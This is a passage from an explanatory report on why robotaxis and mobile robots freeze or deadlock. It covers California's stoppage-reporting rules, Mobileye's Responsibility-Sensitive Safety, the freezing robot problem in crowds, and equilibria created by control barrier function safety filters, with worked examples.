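People have also stopped robotaxis on purpose. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, mentions activists who immobilised cars in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

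| Mechanism | Case | Who gave the cause | Does it resemble a trivially safe solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for permission | San Francisco | Waymo | Partly |
| System failure | Wuhan | Police, as a preliminary finding | No |
| Mutual yielding | Miami Beach | A bystander | Yes, while it lasted |
| Edge of the service area | Causeway ramp | A passenger | Yes |
| Deliberate obstruction | Traffic cones, 2023 | State Assembly | Yes, if the car was following a rule to stay put |
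| Unknown | Culver City | Nobody | Impossible to tell |

*Trivially safe* here means satisfying a safety specification by doing nothing useful. The San Francisco cars only partly fit this description, because they crossed thousands of other dark signals and those that waited needed only an answer to move on. The weakness was an assumption about the surroundings, that somebody would answer promptly.

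If the passenger's account is right, the car on the causeway ramp is the closest match, because a car that must never leave its service area can satisfy that rule by stopping at the edge. The result is a *deadlock*, a state in which every permitted action leaves the vehicle where it is, short of its goal. Choosing a route that did not lead there would have been better. The two cars in Miami Beach also stopped, which avoided a collision, but either could have gone if the other had kept still, so a rule about which car goes first would have let them move.

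A liveness requirement would not have helped in Wuhan if the driving system had failed, because a failed system cannot meet any requirement. Safety would then depend on the fallback, and the SAE definition of a minimal risk condition does not require the car to be in a safe place. Smith has argued for years that the definition should include a minimum standard. He wrote that if a car waiting for remote assistance pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not, it is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4.

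### What caution buys

Waymo says its cars wait for an answer to avoid "inappropriately proceeding through an intersection". A car that misjudges a dark intersection can hit a pedestrian or another car at speed, while a car that waits usually only delays other people. The company has not published how many bad crossings its staff prevented. Its low crash rate, described in the previous section, reflects its driving as a whole and does not isolate the effect of the confirmations.

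A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows that moving again can be worse than staying stopped. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to the State Assembly's paper, the robotaxi stopped at first, but then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. A rule that every stopped car must clear the lane quickly would need an exception for cases like this, and the car would have to recognise when the exception applied.

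Long stops also seem uncommon, though nobody outside the companies and the regulator can calculate a reliable rate. Waymo reports its stoppages to the CPUC every quarter but claims confidentiality for them, and it released the December figures voluntarily. According to the State Assembly's paper, the company was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025, or about 33,000 a day. Six incident reports in San Francisco on an ordinary Saturday would be one for every 5,500 trips statewide. The true rate was probably higher, since only some of the trips were in San Francisco and few people call the city about a stalled car.

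Stops were much more frequent during the power cut. But even if all 1,593 had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than 23 for every 100 successful crossings.

Even a low rate of stoppages can block many streets. The SFMTA complained that the CPUC had approved Waymo's driverless service in August 2023 despite evidence of almost 600 incidents in which driverless cars had interfered with traffic in San Francisco. Members of the public and city workers had reported these incidents, which included stalls and other kinds of interference.

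### California's rules on immobilised vehicles

In California, the CPUC licenses robotaxi passenger service, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the vehicles may drive on public roads. Both agencies now require reports of vehicles that stop, but they define a stop differently.

The CPUC described stoppage events as situations in which automated vehicles "have stopped and are not moving when they should be". Its November 2024 decision made this measurable by counting any stop of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. Operators must include these events in their individual trip reports, as Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements* explains. Waymo objects that only an expert reviewing each stop could tell whether the assistance was necessary.

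Rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 define a *vehicle immobilization* as a stop in an active travel lane after which somebody must retrieve the vehicle or a human must drive it, in person or remotely. For each one, the manufacturer must report how long the vehicle stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's vehicles were immobilized at the same time. Until then, the DMV had learned of such incidents only from social media and the news, according to the State Assembly's paper.

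The DMV's definition of immobilisation excludes most of the stops during the San Francisco power cut. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes the vehicle from a distance, from a remote assistant, who only gives it information or advice. A car that waits half an hour for a remote assistant and then drives on has not been immobilised under this definition. Nearly all the stops during the power cut ended with the car driving on, so they would not appear in the DMV's reports, although the CPUC's definition includes them.

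Neither definition, as worded, includes the over-cautious car that waits 65 minutes for a 500-metre gap in traffic, because the car goes without assistance when the gap comes.

The DMV now also requires reports of hard braking, in which a vehicle slows by at least 3 m/s while braking at more than 5 m/s² for half a second or longer. These reports might reveal needless braking that crash data can miss. But the rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph and only to vehicles with a testing permit, so it leaves out cars that carry paying passengers under a deployment permit.

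The rules on emergencies came into force on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Manufacturers must staff a dedicated telephone line so that emergency officials can reach someone who knows the vehicle's situation within 30 seconds. The California DMV adds in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that local officials can declare an emergency zone, and manufacturers must then direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes.

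These limits apply to answering a call and sending an instruction, but they don't set a deadline for removing a stalled car. The adopted text requires the manufacturer to "issue direction to its fleet". The California DMV chose that wording after commenters objected that an earlier version went beyond state law. A car whose driving system has failed may receive the instruction and still be unable to leave. However, the DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permit if its vehicles violate an emergency zone.

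Under the old rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. It can now order such a cut, restrict where and when the cars may drive, or require a human on board. Police officers can also issue a notice when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic rule, but according to the State Assembly's paper, the notice carries no specified penalty.

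Manufacturers must also give the DMV a safety case that describes what causes a vehicle to request remote assistance and how quickly staff respond. The assumption that staff would respond quickly enough failed in San Francisco, and a regulator can now ask whether it still holds when hundreds of cars request help at once. The rules let the manufacturer choose the response time.

In its February filing, San Francisco's transportation agency, the SFMTA, asked for mandatory emergency plans that become stricter as a fleet grows, and for local authorities to have access to data on the number, duration and location of stoppages. Waymo told the CPUC, in answer to its questions, that the outage had raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking.

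On 14 August 2026, CPUC staff approved Waymo's updated safety plan for its expansion in California (CPUC, 2026). The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) is a proposal dated 4 September, and the commission could vote on it from 8 October. It covers exemptions, suspended permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but has no section on stoppages or emergency planning.

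## How do worst-case assumptions bring a vehicle to a halt?

A safety rule can leave a vehicle with no permitted movement, even if the vehicle is rewarded for reaching its destination. This happens when the rule must hold whatever other road users do, and the engineer's model lets them do almost anything. For each way forward, the planner finds some behaviour by other road users that would cause a collision, so it rejects every option and the vehicle stays where it is.

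The best-known attempt to keep a mathematical guarantee without bringing the vehicle to a halt is Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other cars, that cannot escape if they close in. The paper defines an action as "absolutely safe" if no accident can follow it at any future time, and no action available to this car meets that standard. A rule could forbid the car from getting into such a position, but every motorway with more than two lanes leads to it, so the rule "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

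### The three aims of RSS

RSS is meant to be a precise version of the *duty of care*, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Its rules should be *sound*, meaning that they match how people understand the duty of care. They should be *useful*, meaning that they allow agile driving, because an overly defensive car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. They should also be *efficiently verifiable*, so that an engineer can prove that a car follows them. Proving this is hard because a harmless-looking action may lead, much later, to an accident that is the car's fault.

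Soundness and usefulness conflict if "reasonable care" means preparing for everything that others could physically do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that human drivers don't do this, because it would make driving impossible. People prepare for the worst behaviour they can reasonably expect, and RSS expresses those expectations as numbers.

Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* why any proof of this kind needs such assumptions. A following car must allow for emergency braking by the car in front, but not for a comet that hits that car and stops it instantly. If a comet causes a crash, the car behind is not responsible. RSS treats another driver's reckless behaviour in the same way.

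The assumptions come from five informal rules:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

### The safe distance

The first rule becomes a formula for the distance that a car must keep from the car in front. The worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as the model allows while the rear car, which hasn't reacted yet, is still accelerating. The required distance is

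d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_own) − v_f²/(2·b_front),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The highest acceleration that the rear car may use during the response time is a. After that it brakes at b_own or harder, and b_front is the hardest braking that the model allows the front car.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last, which is subtracted, is the front car's braking distance.

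Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, and the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds. If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the required distance is 7.5 + 0.4 + 34.0 − 14.1, or about 28 metres.

The formula compares the positions of the two cars only after both have stopped. Hasuo's proof shows why this is enough. The rear car brakes more gently than the front car, so once it is the faster of the two, it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

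The argument fails if the rear car brakes harder than the front car. Suppose a car at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² behind a car that slows from 10 m/s at 2 m/s², with no response delay. Both need 25 metres to stop, so the formula gives a required distance of zero. But the rear car gains more than 8 metres on the front car before their speeds match, and hits it unless the initial gap was larger than that. An engineer who assumes stronger brakes to shorten the required distance has to check for this case.

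### The proof and the car that never starts

A situation is *dangerous* if the distance between the cars is less than the formula requires. The rear car must then make what RSS calls the *proper response*. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that it must brake at b_own or harder for as long as the situation is dangerous. If it has stopped and the situation is still dangerous, it must remain stopped.

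Hasuo describes an RSS rule as a condition paired with a proper response. The car can check the condition instantly, because it depends only on current positions and speeds. If the condition holds, the proper response avoids a collision from then on. The response usually ends with the car at a halt.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that responds properly never hits the car in front. They assume that no car reverses and that the front car never brakes harder than b_front. The proof constructs a series of times t₁, t₂, and so on, with no danger at any of them and no collision in between:

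1. Let t₁ be the moment when the rear car first drives off. The situation is not dangerous then, because the proper response forbids starting in a dangerous one. The rear car cannot have hit anyone from behind before it moved.
2. Suppose the situation is not dangerous at tᵢ. If it never becomes dangerous again, there is no later collision, since a collision is always preceded by danger.
3. Otherwise, the rear car responds properly until either the danger has passed or it has stopped. By the definition of the safe distance, it doesn't hit the front car in the meantime.
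4. If the danger has passed, that moment is the next time in the series. If the rear car has stopped, the next time is the moment when it starts again.

A car that never drives off has no t₁, so there is nothing to prove. A car that stops in step 3 and never starts again also complies, because it can't hit anyone from behind while it stands still. RSS extends the theorem to roads with several lanes, where there are no collisions if every car responds properly, an outcome its designers call "utopia". The induction in that proof starts when any of the cars first drives off, so "utopia" also includes the case where every car stays parked.

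In RSS, each car ahead sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and meeting the lowest limit satisfies all the others. This makes the proof manageable, but it also leaves the vehicle free to stop, because ordinary braking never breaks one limit to meet another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if a rule also required a car to speed up when somebody approaches fast from behind, a car between a braking driver and a speeding one would have to brake and accelerate at once. RSS avoids this contradiction by never requiring a car to speed up for the sake of the car behind.

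Roohi and colleagues left one clause out of their benchmark because it seemed to forbid a stopped car from ever moving forward again. That clause is probably part of the formal definition of the proper response, under which "any non-positive acceleration is allowed" once the situation is safe. On a more generous reading, the limits apply only while the situation is dangerous.

The rules were designed to be useful as well as safe, but the theorem covers only their safety and does not guarantee that the car will make progress. An extension called Goal-Aware RSS also requires the engineer to prove that the car will reach its goal.

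### What the parameters cost

The designers acknowledge that the numbers in the formula control a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. The rear car cannot know how hard the car in front can brake, so the formula assumes a maximum, b_front. If the engineer makes b_front very large, the assumption almost never fails, but the required distance grows. If b_front is infinite, the last term vanishes and the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. This raises the required distance from 28 to 42 metres in the example, and from 83 to 139 metres at 30 m/s.

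A lane of 5-metre cars travelling at 15 m/s, each keeping exactly the required distance, carries about 1,640 cars an hour with the 28-metre rule and 1,150 with the 42-metre rule. Drivers in neighbouring lanes would also move into the longer gaps, and the car would have to drop back each time.

The smaller value of b_front also carries a risk. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the model allows only 8, it stops 2.8 metres shorter than the model predicts, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at just under 5 m/s. At this driving speed, a moderate error in the assumption therefore causes a moderate collision, which the 42-metre rule prevents by adding 14 metres to every gap.

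The other parameters matter as much. If the ego vehicle can count on braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required distance shrinks from 28 metres to about 17. With a response time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s², example values that Hasuo cites, the distance is 21 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these parameters, because they determine what drivers may assume about each other. Hasuo reports that some participants in standardisation work, notably on the IEEE 2846 standard, advocate using RSS.

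### A crossing the car may never enter

In car-following, an extreme assumption slows the ego vehicle down. At an intersection it can keep the vehicle from ever going.

Suppose the ego vehicle is at its stop line and needs to travel 20 metres to clear the main road. Accelerating from rest at 2 m/s², it needs √(2 × 20/2), or about 4.5 seconds. It can see 80 metres along the main road before a building blocks its view. It may enter only if no other vehicle, seen or unseen, could reach the crossing point before it has cleared the road.

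If the engineer assumes that traffic on the main road travels at a steady 15 m/s, a vehicle covers 67 metres in that time, so the ego vehicle may go when the visible 80 metres are empty.

If the engineer assumes instead that vehicles may accelerate at 3 m/s² throughout, a vehicle covers 67 + 30 = 97 metres. One that is just out of sight could then arrive in time, so the ego vehicle may not enter. Waiting doesn't help, because the view never extends beyond 80 metres. The over-cautious car that required a 500-metre gap could still go when one came, but this car would never go, even if the road were empty.

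A vehicle that accelerated throughout those 4.5 seconds would reach 28 m/s, about 100 km/h. A cap on speed makes the model more plausible, but whether the ego vehicle may go then depends on the cap. If vehicles may accelerate only up to 20 m/s, they cover 85 metres and the ego vehicle still has to wait. With a cap of 18 m/s, they cover 79 metres and it may go. The ego vehicle could also pull out faster. At 3 m/s², it clears the road in 3.7 seconds, and even a vehicle that accelerates the whole time covers only 75 metres.

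At intersections, RSS instead lets a car without priority enter if the car with priority can stop in time, which its designers call crucial in dense traffic. They reject the idea that a careful driver must wait for a gap so large that nobody else has to react. With the parameters above, a car at 15 m/s needs 42 metres to stop, or 57 if its driver takes a second to respond. Both distances are well within the visible 80 metres. The ego vehicle can therefore cross, but its safety depends on the other driver braking if necessary.

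Planners often represent worst-case behaviour with a *reachable set*, which contains every position a road user could occupy at a given time without exceeding the assumed limits. In the crossing example, the set includes the intersection only under the second assumption. The uncertainty from acceleration grows with the square of time. After three seconds, a limit of 3 m/s² adds 13.5 metres in each direction along the road, and a limit of 10 m/s² adds 45 metres.

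*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses reachable sets to decide which perception errors matter for safety. It bases its acceleration limits on typical driving rather than a bound of 10 m/s², which would make nearly every object count as a collision risk. It also tests a narrower method that predicts one position per vehicle. This method flags fewer objects but can miss collisions that a later manoeuvre would make possible.

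### The freezing robot problem

Robots that move through crowds get stuck in a similar way. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the *freezing robot problem*, in which the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe once the surroundings are complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a safe path usually exists.

An obvious explanation is that predictions become less precise further into the future. Suppose a robot knows a person's exact position and velocity, but the velocity then drifts at random, by about 0.5 m/s in each direction in the first second. The region that contains the person with 95% probability covers about 1.6 square metres after one second and about 100 after four. A few regions of that size fill a room, leaving the robot no free path.

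Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that this is not the root cause. He considers a planner that is given everyone's exact future path and minimises the total of its own path length and a penalty for each collision. The planner still has to fit between those paths. As more people enter a fixed area, their paths fill it, and the total rises even for the best plan. Uncertainty only spreads the people over more of the space, so it cannot lower the total.

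Better predictions therefore help only up to a certain crowd density, and the argument doesn't establish what that density is. Even a few people can block the robot if they walk shoulder to shoulder across a corridor, however well it predicts where they are going.

The weak point is the assumption that people will walk the same paths whatever the robot does, when in fact they make room for each other. Trautman shows video of pedestrians walking side by side who part when somebody comes toward them. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also concludes that the robot needs a model of mutual avoidance, since even perfect predictions of individuals don't solve the problem.

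### Expecting people to make room

The remedy that Trautman and Krause proposed is to predict the robot and the people together. Their model, *interacting Gaussian processes*, starts with a separate probability distribution over the possible paths of each person and of the robot. It multiplies these by a factor for every pair and every moment that makes near-collisions unlikely:

1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²),

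where d is the distance between the two, h is a safety margin, and α is between 0.9 and 0.99. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two would be in the same place, 0.4 at distance h and almost 1 at three times h. A set of paths in which the robot goes straight and two people each step aside can then be more probable than one in which nobody gives way. The robot finds the most probable set of paths, takes the first step of its own path, observes what the people do and calculates again.

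Trautman considered a simpler model in which everybody gives way to the robot, but rejected it because the robot would be obnoxious and potentially dangerous. In the joint model, the robot also adjusts to the people. If somebody keeps coming toward the robot, its observations eventually outweigh its expectation that they will step aside, and it goes around them.

He first tested the method on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In ten runs, the planner had the same start and goal as a pedestrian who had walked through an oncoming crowd. The cooperative planner's paths averaged 370 pixels in length, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that did not model cooperation. But the crowd in the video had already made room for a person, so the test showed only that the planner predicted the opening.

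Trautman, Ma and colleagues ran their main test in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013) reports 488 runs in which a robot had to cross six metres of floor among unscripted lunchtime customers. Overhead cameras tracked the people, and the planner received the positions of the five most likely to collide with the robot. If the robot came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

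| Planner | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts people, but not their reactions to the robot | 126 | 63% unsafe |
| Cooperative | 89 | 28% unsafe |
| Cooperative, and also models where people may be heading | 108 | 19% unsafe |
| Reactive: drives straight ahead, as fast as it judges safe | not given | Never unsafe, but no progress in dense crowds |
| Human with a remote control | 85 | Never unsafe |

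Modeling cooperation made a large difference, but the gap between the two cooperative planners could be due to chance. The planner without a cooperation model tended to creep along the walls to avoid people, but couldn't steer precisely enough to do so. Its 63% counts the runs that the operator had to stop, which is a different failure from standing still.

The researchers had tuned the reactive planner to be as aggressive as possible while remaining safe, but it still stopped moving forward when the density exceeded 0.55 people per square metre, or about 11 people in the 20-square-metre test area. It then in effect waited for the crowd to thin out. A score that measured only safety would rank it level with the human operators.

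### When people do not cooperate

The cooperative robot is safe only to the extent that people behave as the model predicts, and Trautman and colleagues concede that this assumption is "presumably" untrue. Their results support that concession. Even the best planner was unsafe in about one run in five, and no autonomous planner that entered the densest crowds (above 0.8 people per square metre) was reliably safe there.

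People must also notice the robot before they can make room for it. Customers hardly saw the original version once the density exceeded 0.3 people per square metre, so the researchers gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. They also tried an established method in which all agents share the work of avoiding each other by a fixed rule, but it behaved erratically with noisy tracking data, and people don't follow the rule.

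Errors did little harm in the cafeteria because the robot moved slowly and could stop from full speed in half a second. The reactive planner's top speed was 0.3 m/s, from which the robot stops within about 8 centimetres. A car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs more than 6 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If the car pulls out based on a prediction that a van will slow down, it may be too late to stop short of the van's path by the time the car detects that the van isn't slowing.

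RSS also depends on other drivers, because its proof assumes that they stay within stated limits, such as a maximum braking rate. If someone exceeds a limit, the broken assumption is easy to identify. The cooperative model instead requires a correct estimate of how likely people are to step aside. It gives the robot a reasonable plan but no proof that it will not hit anyone.

### Smaller prediction sets

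More recent work tries to keep a stated guarantee with smaller sets. One approach is *conformal prediction*, which uses past prediction errors to draw a circle around each predicted position. If an engineer has 99 past errors and wants 95% confidence, the radius is the 95th smallest error. The next error has at least a 95% chance of being within that radius if it comes from the same conditions as the past ones.

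Even this becomes conservative in a crowd. If the robot faces 20 people and the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 are inside their 95% circles is only 36%. To be 95% sure of all of them, an engineer can require 99.75% for each. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this doubles the area of every circle.

The condition about past errors fails when the robot itself changes how people move. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) addresses this by having the robot make a plan, simulate how the crowd would respond, adjust the circles and plan again. Simulated experiments compare this method with circles calculated in advance from a crowd without a robot, and with circles that adapt to recent movements, all at a failure probability of 5%. The main measure is the share of runs in which the robot reaches its goal without a collision, so freezing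 and crashing both count as failures and the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

Planners can also recalculate the sets as they go. In *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (2026), the planner plots a route around reachable sets that depend on direction of travel, and updates both as the vehicles move. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) learns the sets while the vehicle is driving. New observations help because the sets are largest at the furthest future times, and the vehicle can replace those sets before then. They help less at the crossing, where the ego vehicle has to commit before it can see what is coming.

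## Why do safety filters and learned controllers get stuck?

A vehicle can also stop permanently even when nothing around it moves and its map is perfect. This happens with safety filters, which correct another controller's actions, and with controllers that learn from rewards and penalties.

A *safety filter* sits between a controller and the motors. It passes on the controller's proposed action if that action is safe and otherwise substitutes a safe one. As Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) explain in *When are safety filters safe?*, the filter deals only with safety and the controller with everything else, so an engineer can put a filter behind many different controllers. But this also means that nothing in the filter refers to the goal.

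### The barrier inequality

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a function h of the system's state that is non-negative where the system is safe. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, set out the construction, which has three steps:

1. Define the safe set as all states x with h(x) ≥ 0. On its boundary, h(x) = 0.
2. Limit how fast h may fall by requiring dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, close to it only slowly, and on the boundary not at all.
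3. Among all actions that satisfy this inequality, choose the one nearest to the controller's proposal.

The second step provides the safety proof. If h never falls faster than the inequality allows, then h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), which is never negative. The third step is a small optimisation problem, a *quadratic program*, which minimises a squared distance under a linear constraint. For a robot that sets its velocity directly, the solution is a formula. If the controller proposes velocity v, the filter outputs

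u = v, if ∇h·v + γh ≥ 0, and otherwise u = v − ((∇h·v + γh)/‖∇h‖²)·∇h.

The gradient ∇h points in the direction h grows fastest, which here is directly away from the obstacle. The filter therefore only pushes the robot away from the obstacle, never sideways around it.

### A robot in front of a disc

Suppose a point robot starts at (−3, 0) and its goal is at (3, 0), with distances in metres. A disc of radius 1 centred on the origin lies between them. The controller always proposes 1 m/s straight toward the goal. The barrier function is h = x² + y² − 1, and γ is 1 per second.

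On the line from start to goal, the gradient is (2x, 0), so the inequality becomes 2x·u ≥ −(x² − 1), where u is the forward speed. Since x is negative, this means u ≤ (x² − 1)/(2|x|).

| Position x | h | Permitted forward speed (m/s) | Actual speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 8 | 1.33 | 1 |
| −2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −1.5 | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| −1.1 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

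The filter begins to slow the robot 2.4 metres from the origin. From then on h shrinks by a factor of e every second, and ten seconds later the robot is about a tenth of a millimetre from the disc and almost stationary. It satisfies G h ≥ 0 but never reaches the goal.

A larger γ only makes the robot brake later. With γ = 10 it drives at full speed until it is 1.1 metres from the origin, but the permitted speed at the edge is still zero. Mestres and colleagues prove more generally that the places where such a filter stops a system short of its goal do not depend on γ or on which valid barrier function the engineer picks for the same safe set.

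At the edge, the inequality still allows any velocity that doesn't point into the disc, so the robot could drive straight up along the edge at full speed. It stops because zero is the permitted velocity closest to "1 m/s forward". This is not a deadlock in the strict sense, because the filter would let the robot move.

### Why a push helps at a disc but not at a wall

If the robot is nudged one centimetre along the edge of the disc, the direction to the goal gains a small component along the edge. The filter leaves this component alone, so the robot moves further from the centre line. At an angle θ around the disc from the stopping point, it moves along the edge at 3·sin θ/√(10 + 6·cos θ) m/s. The angle at first grows by a factor of e every 1.3 seconds, and after about seven seconds the robot has gone far enough round to drive straight to the goal. A nudge of one millimetre would add only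 about three seconds, so the noise in a real robot's sensors and motors would probably be enough to free it.

If the disc is replaced with a flat wall at x = −1 that extends five metres to either side, the robot again stops at (−1, 0). If a push then moves it a metre along the wall, the goal lies diagonally ahead, slightly back toward the centre line. The filter removes the part of the motion that points into the wall, and in under 20 seconds the remaining part brings the robot back to within a centimetre of where it was stuck. Only a push past the end of the wall would free it.

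The disc and the wall differ in whether sliding along the obstacle brings the robot closer to the goal. On the disc, the straight-line distance to the goal is √(10 + 6·cos θ), and any step along the edge from the stopping point shortens it. At the wall, the distance is √(16 + y²), which is shortest where the robot is stuck.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that filters of this family can create such stable resting points. They studied a widely used program that combines the barrier inequality with a *control Lyapunov function* V, which measures how far the system is from its goal. The program must keep the barrier inequality but may relax the requirement that V keeps falling. For a robot that sets its own velocity, they prove that a resting point x* on the boundary is stable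 if

H_V − c·H_h > 0.

H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives of V and h at x*, which describe their curvature, and c is the number for which ∇V = c·∇h at x*. If V is half the squared distance to the goal, H_V is 1 in every direction. A flat wall has no curvature, so the left side is 1 and the resting point is stable. For the disc, c and H_h are both 2, so the left side is 1 − 4 = −3. The test is only sufficient for stability, so failing it doesn't prove that the point is unstable, but the calculation above does.

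A disc can also trap a robot if the controller doesn't head straight for the goal. Reis and colleagues simulated a disc of radius 1.5 at (0, 3), with the goal at the origin, and used V = 3x² + ½y², which weights sideways error six times as heavily as error in the direction of travel. At the top of the disc, a sideways step of length s along the edge raises V by about 1.5s², so the robot returns to the top. With equal weights, the same step would lower V and the robot would escape. One simulated robot started at (4, 4), well clear of the disc, and never reached the goal.

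A car that tries hard to stay in the centre of its lane gets stuck behind a broken-down lorry in much the same way. Its controller proposes to drive forward and correct any sideways drift, so the filter only brakes. A route planner that proposes a path round the lorry avoids the problem, because the filter then has a sideways motion to let through. The traps described here therefore depend on a controller that doesn't plan far ahead, as well as on the filter.

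### Resting points, loops and runaways

If a robot moves in a plane with one obstacle of limited size, no controller that reacts continuously to the robot's position can remove every unwanted resting point. From some starting points the robot passes the obstacle on the left, and from others it passes on the right. Between them there must be starting points from which it passes on neither side.

Mestres and colleagues assume that each remaining unwanted resting point is either stable, meaning that the robot returns to it after a small push, or a *saddle*, which attracts the robot from exactly one line of approach and repels it otherwise. Under this assumption, they find that a single obstacle always has one more saddle than stable points, so the total number of unwanted resting points is odd. The best case is a single saddle, as with the robot and the disc. The robot then reaches the goal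 from almost every starting point, provided that it cannot loop endlessly. In a plane, a large enough γ rules out such loops.

The worse case for a disc-shaped obstacle is two saddle points and a stable point, where the robot can get trapped. Mestres and colleagues prove that both this case and the single-saddle case can arise from controllers that, without the filter, approach the goal at the same rates. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the controller's own performance whether adding the filter will create a trap. If the obstacle is round and the robot can move in every direction, there is always some controller that leaves only the single saddle.

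The shape of the obstacle can make the problem worse. In one example, the obstacle is shaped like a peanut, about 8.7 units long and 3.3 thick, narrowing to 1.9 in the middle. A robot that approaches from the side away from the goal settles in the dent, however strongly its controller pulls it toward the goal in either direction.

A filtered system can also keep moving without reaching the goal. In another example, the obstacle is a ball of radius 1. The controller alone would spiral in to the goal, but with the filter the system can circle forever on the far side of the ball in a ring of radius 0.92. This loop exists for every value of γ, and it satisfies a specification that only rules out standing still.

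Other systems diverge instead of getting stuck. Mestres and colleagues show that for any linear system with fewer inputs than state variables, there is a safe set in which some starting points lead to infinity, whatever the controller does. Choi and colleagues examine systems in which the filter keeps h non-negative but makes variables that h does not contain grow without limit. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (Lawan, Carrasco and Su, 2026) gives the example of two masses joined by a flexible link. The system is stable when the filter is always off or always on, but it diverges because the filter keeps switching between the two. An evaluation that checks only whether h stayed non-negative would record all these runs as successes.

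In one proposed repair, Reis and colleagues let the program rotate V as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the pull toward the goal never points straight into the obstacle. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) finds every possible resting point of the combined program for a much wider class of systems and proposes a modified program.

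### Two filtered cars at one crossing

Filters can also make several vehicles stop in front of each other. Suppose two cars approach a crossing point on perpendicular roads at 1 m/s and must stay at least 4 metres apart. If car A is s_A metres from the crossing point and car B is s_B metres from it, the barrier function is h = s_A² + s_B² − 16. Each car has its own filter, which is responsible for half of the limit on how fast h may fall. With γ = 1, the filters limit car A's speed to h/(4·s_A) and car B's to h/(4·s_B).

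If the two cars arrive together, both start slowing 4 metres from the crossing point and stop 2.8 metres from it. Neither filter then allows any forward speed, because h is zero. If the cars cannot reverse, this is a deadlock in the strict sense.

This can happen even when the cars aren't perfectly matched. While both filters are active, s_A² and s_B² fall at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant. Car A gets through only if this difference exceeds 16, which in this example requires a lead of about two metres. With a smaller lead, car A still stops, but nearer to the crossing point than car B. From outside, this would look like the two Waymo cars in Miami Beach that a bystander thought were waiting for each other, though their software may have been doing something else.

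Robots that can move freely in a plane also get stuck, even though they can slide round each other as the single robot slid round the disc. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) proves that, for groups of robots with barrier-function filters, the set of states in which they stall is never empty, is bounded, and lies entirely on the boundary of the safe set. The paper uses "deadlock" for any such stall, even when a sideways move would still be safe.

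Their later paper, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, describes the stalled state as a balance of forces in which each robot's pull toward its goal exactly cancels the push from the constraints with its neighbours. This happens when the robots are on the brink of violating the safety rule, so the filter is working correctly when progress ends.

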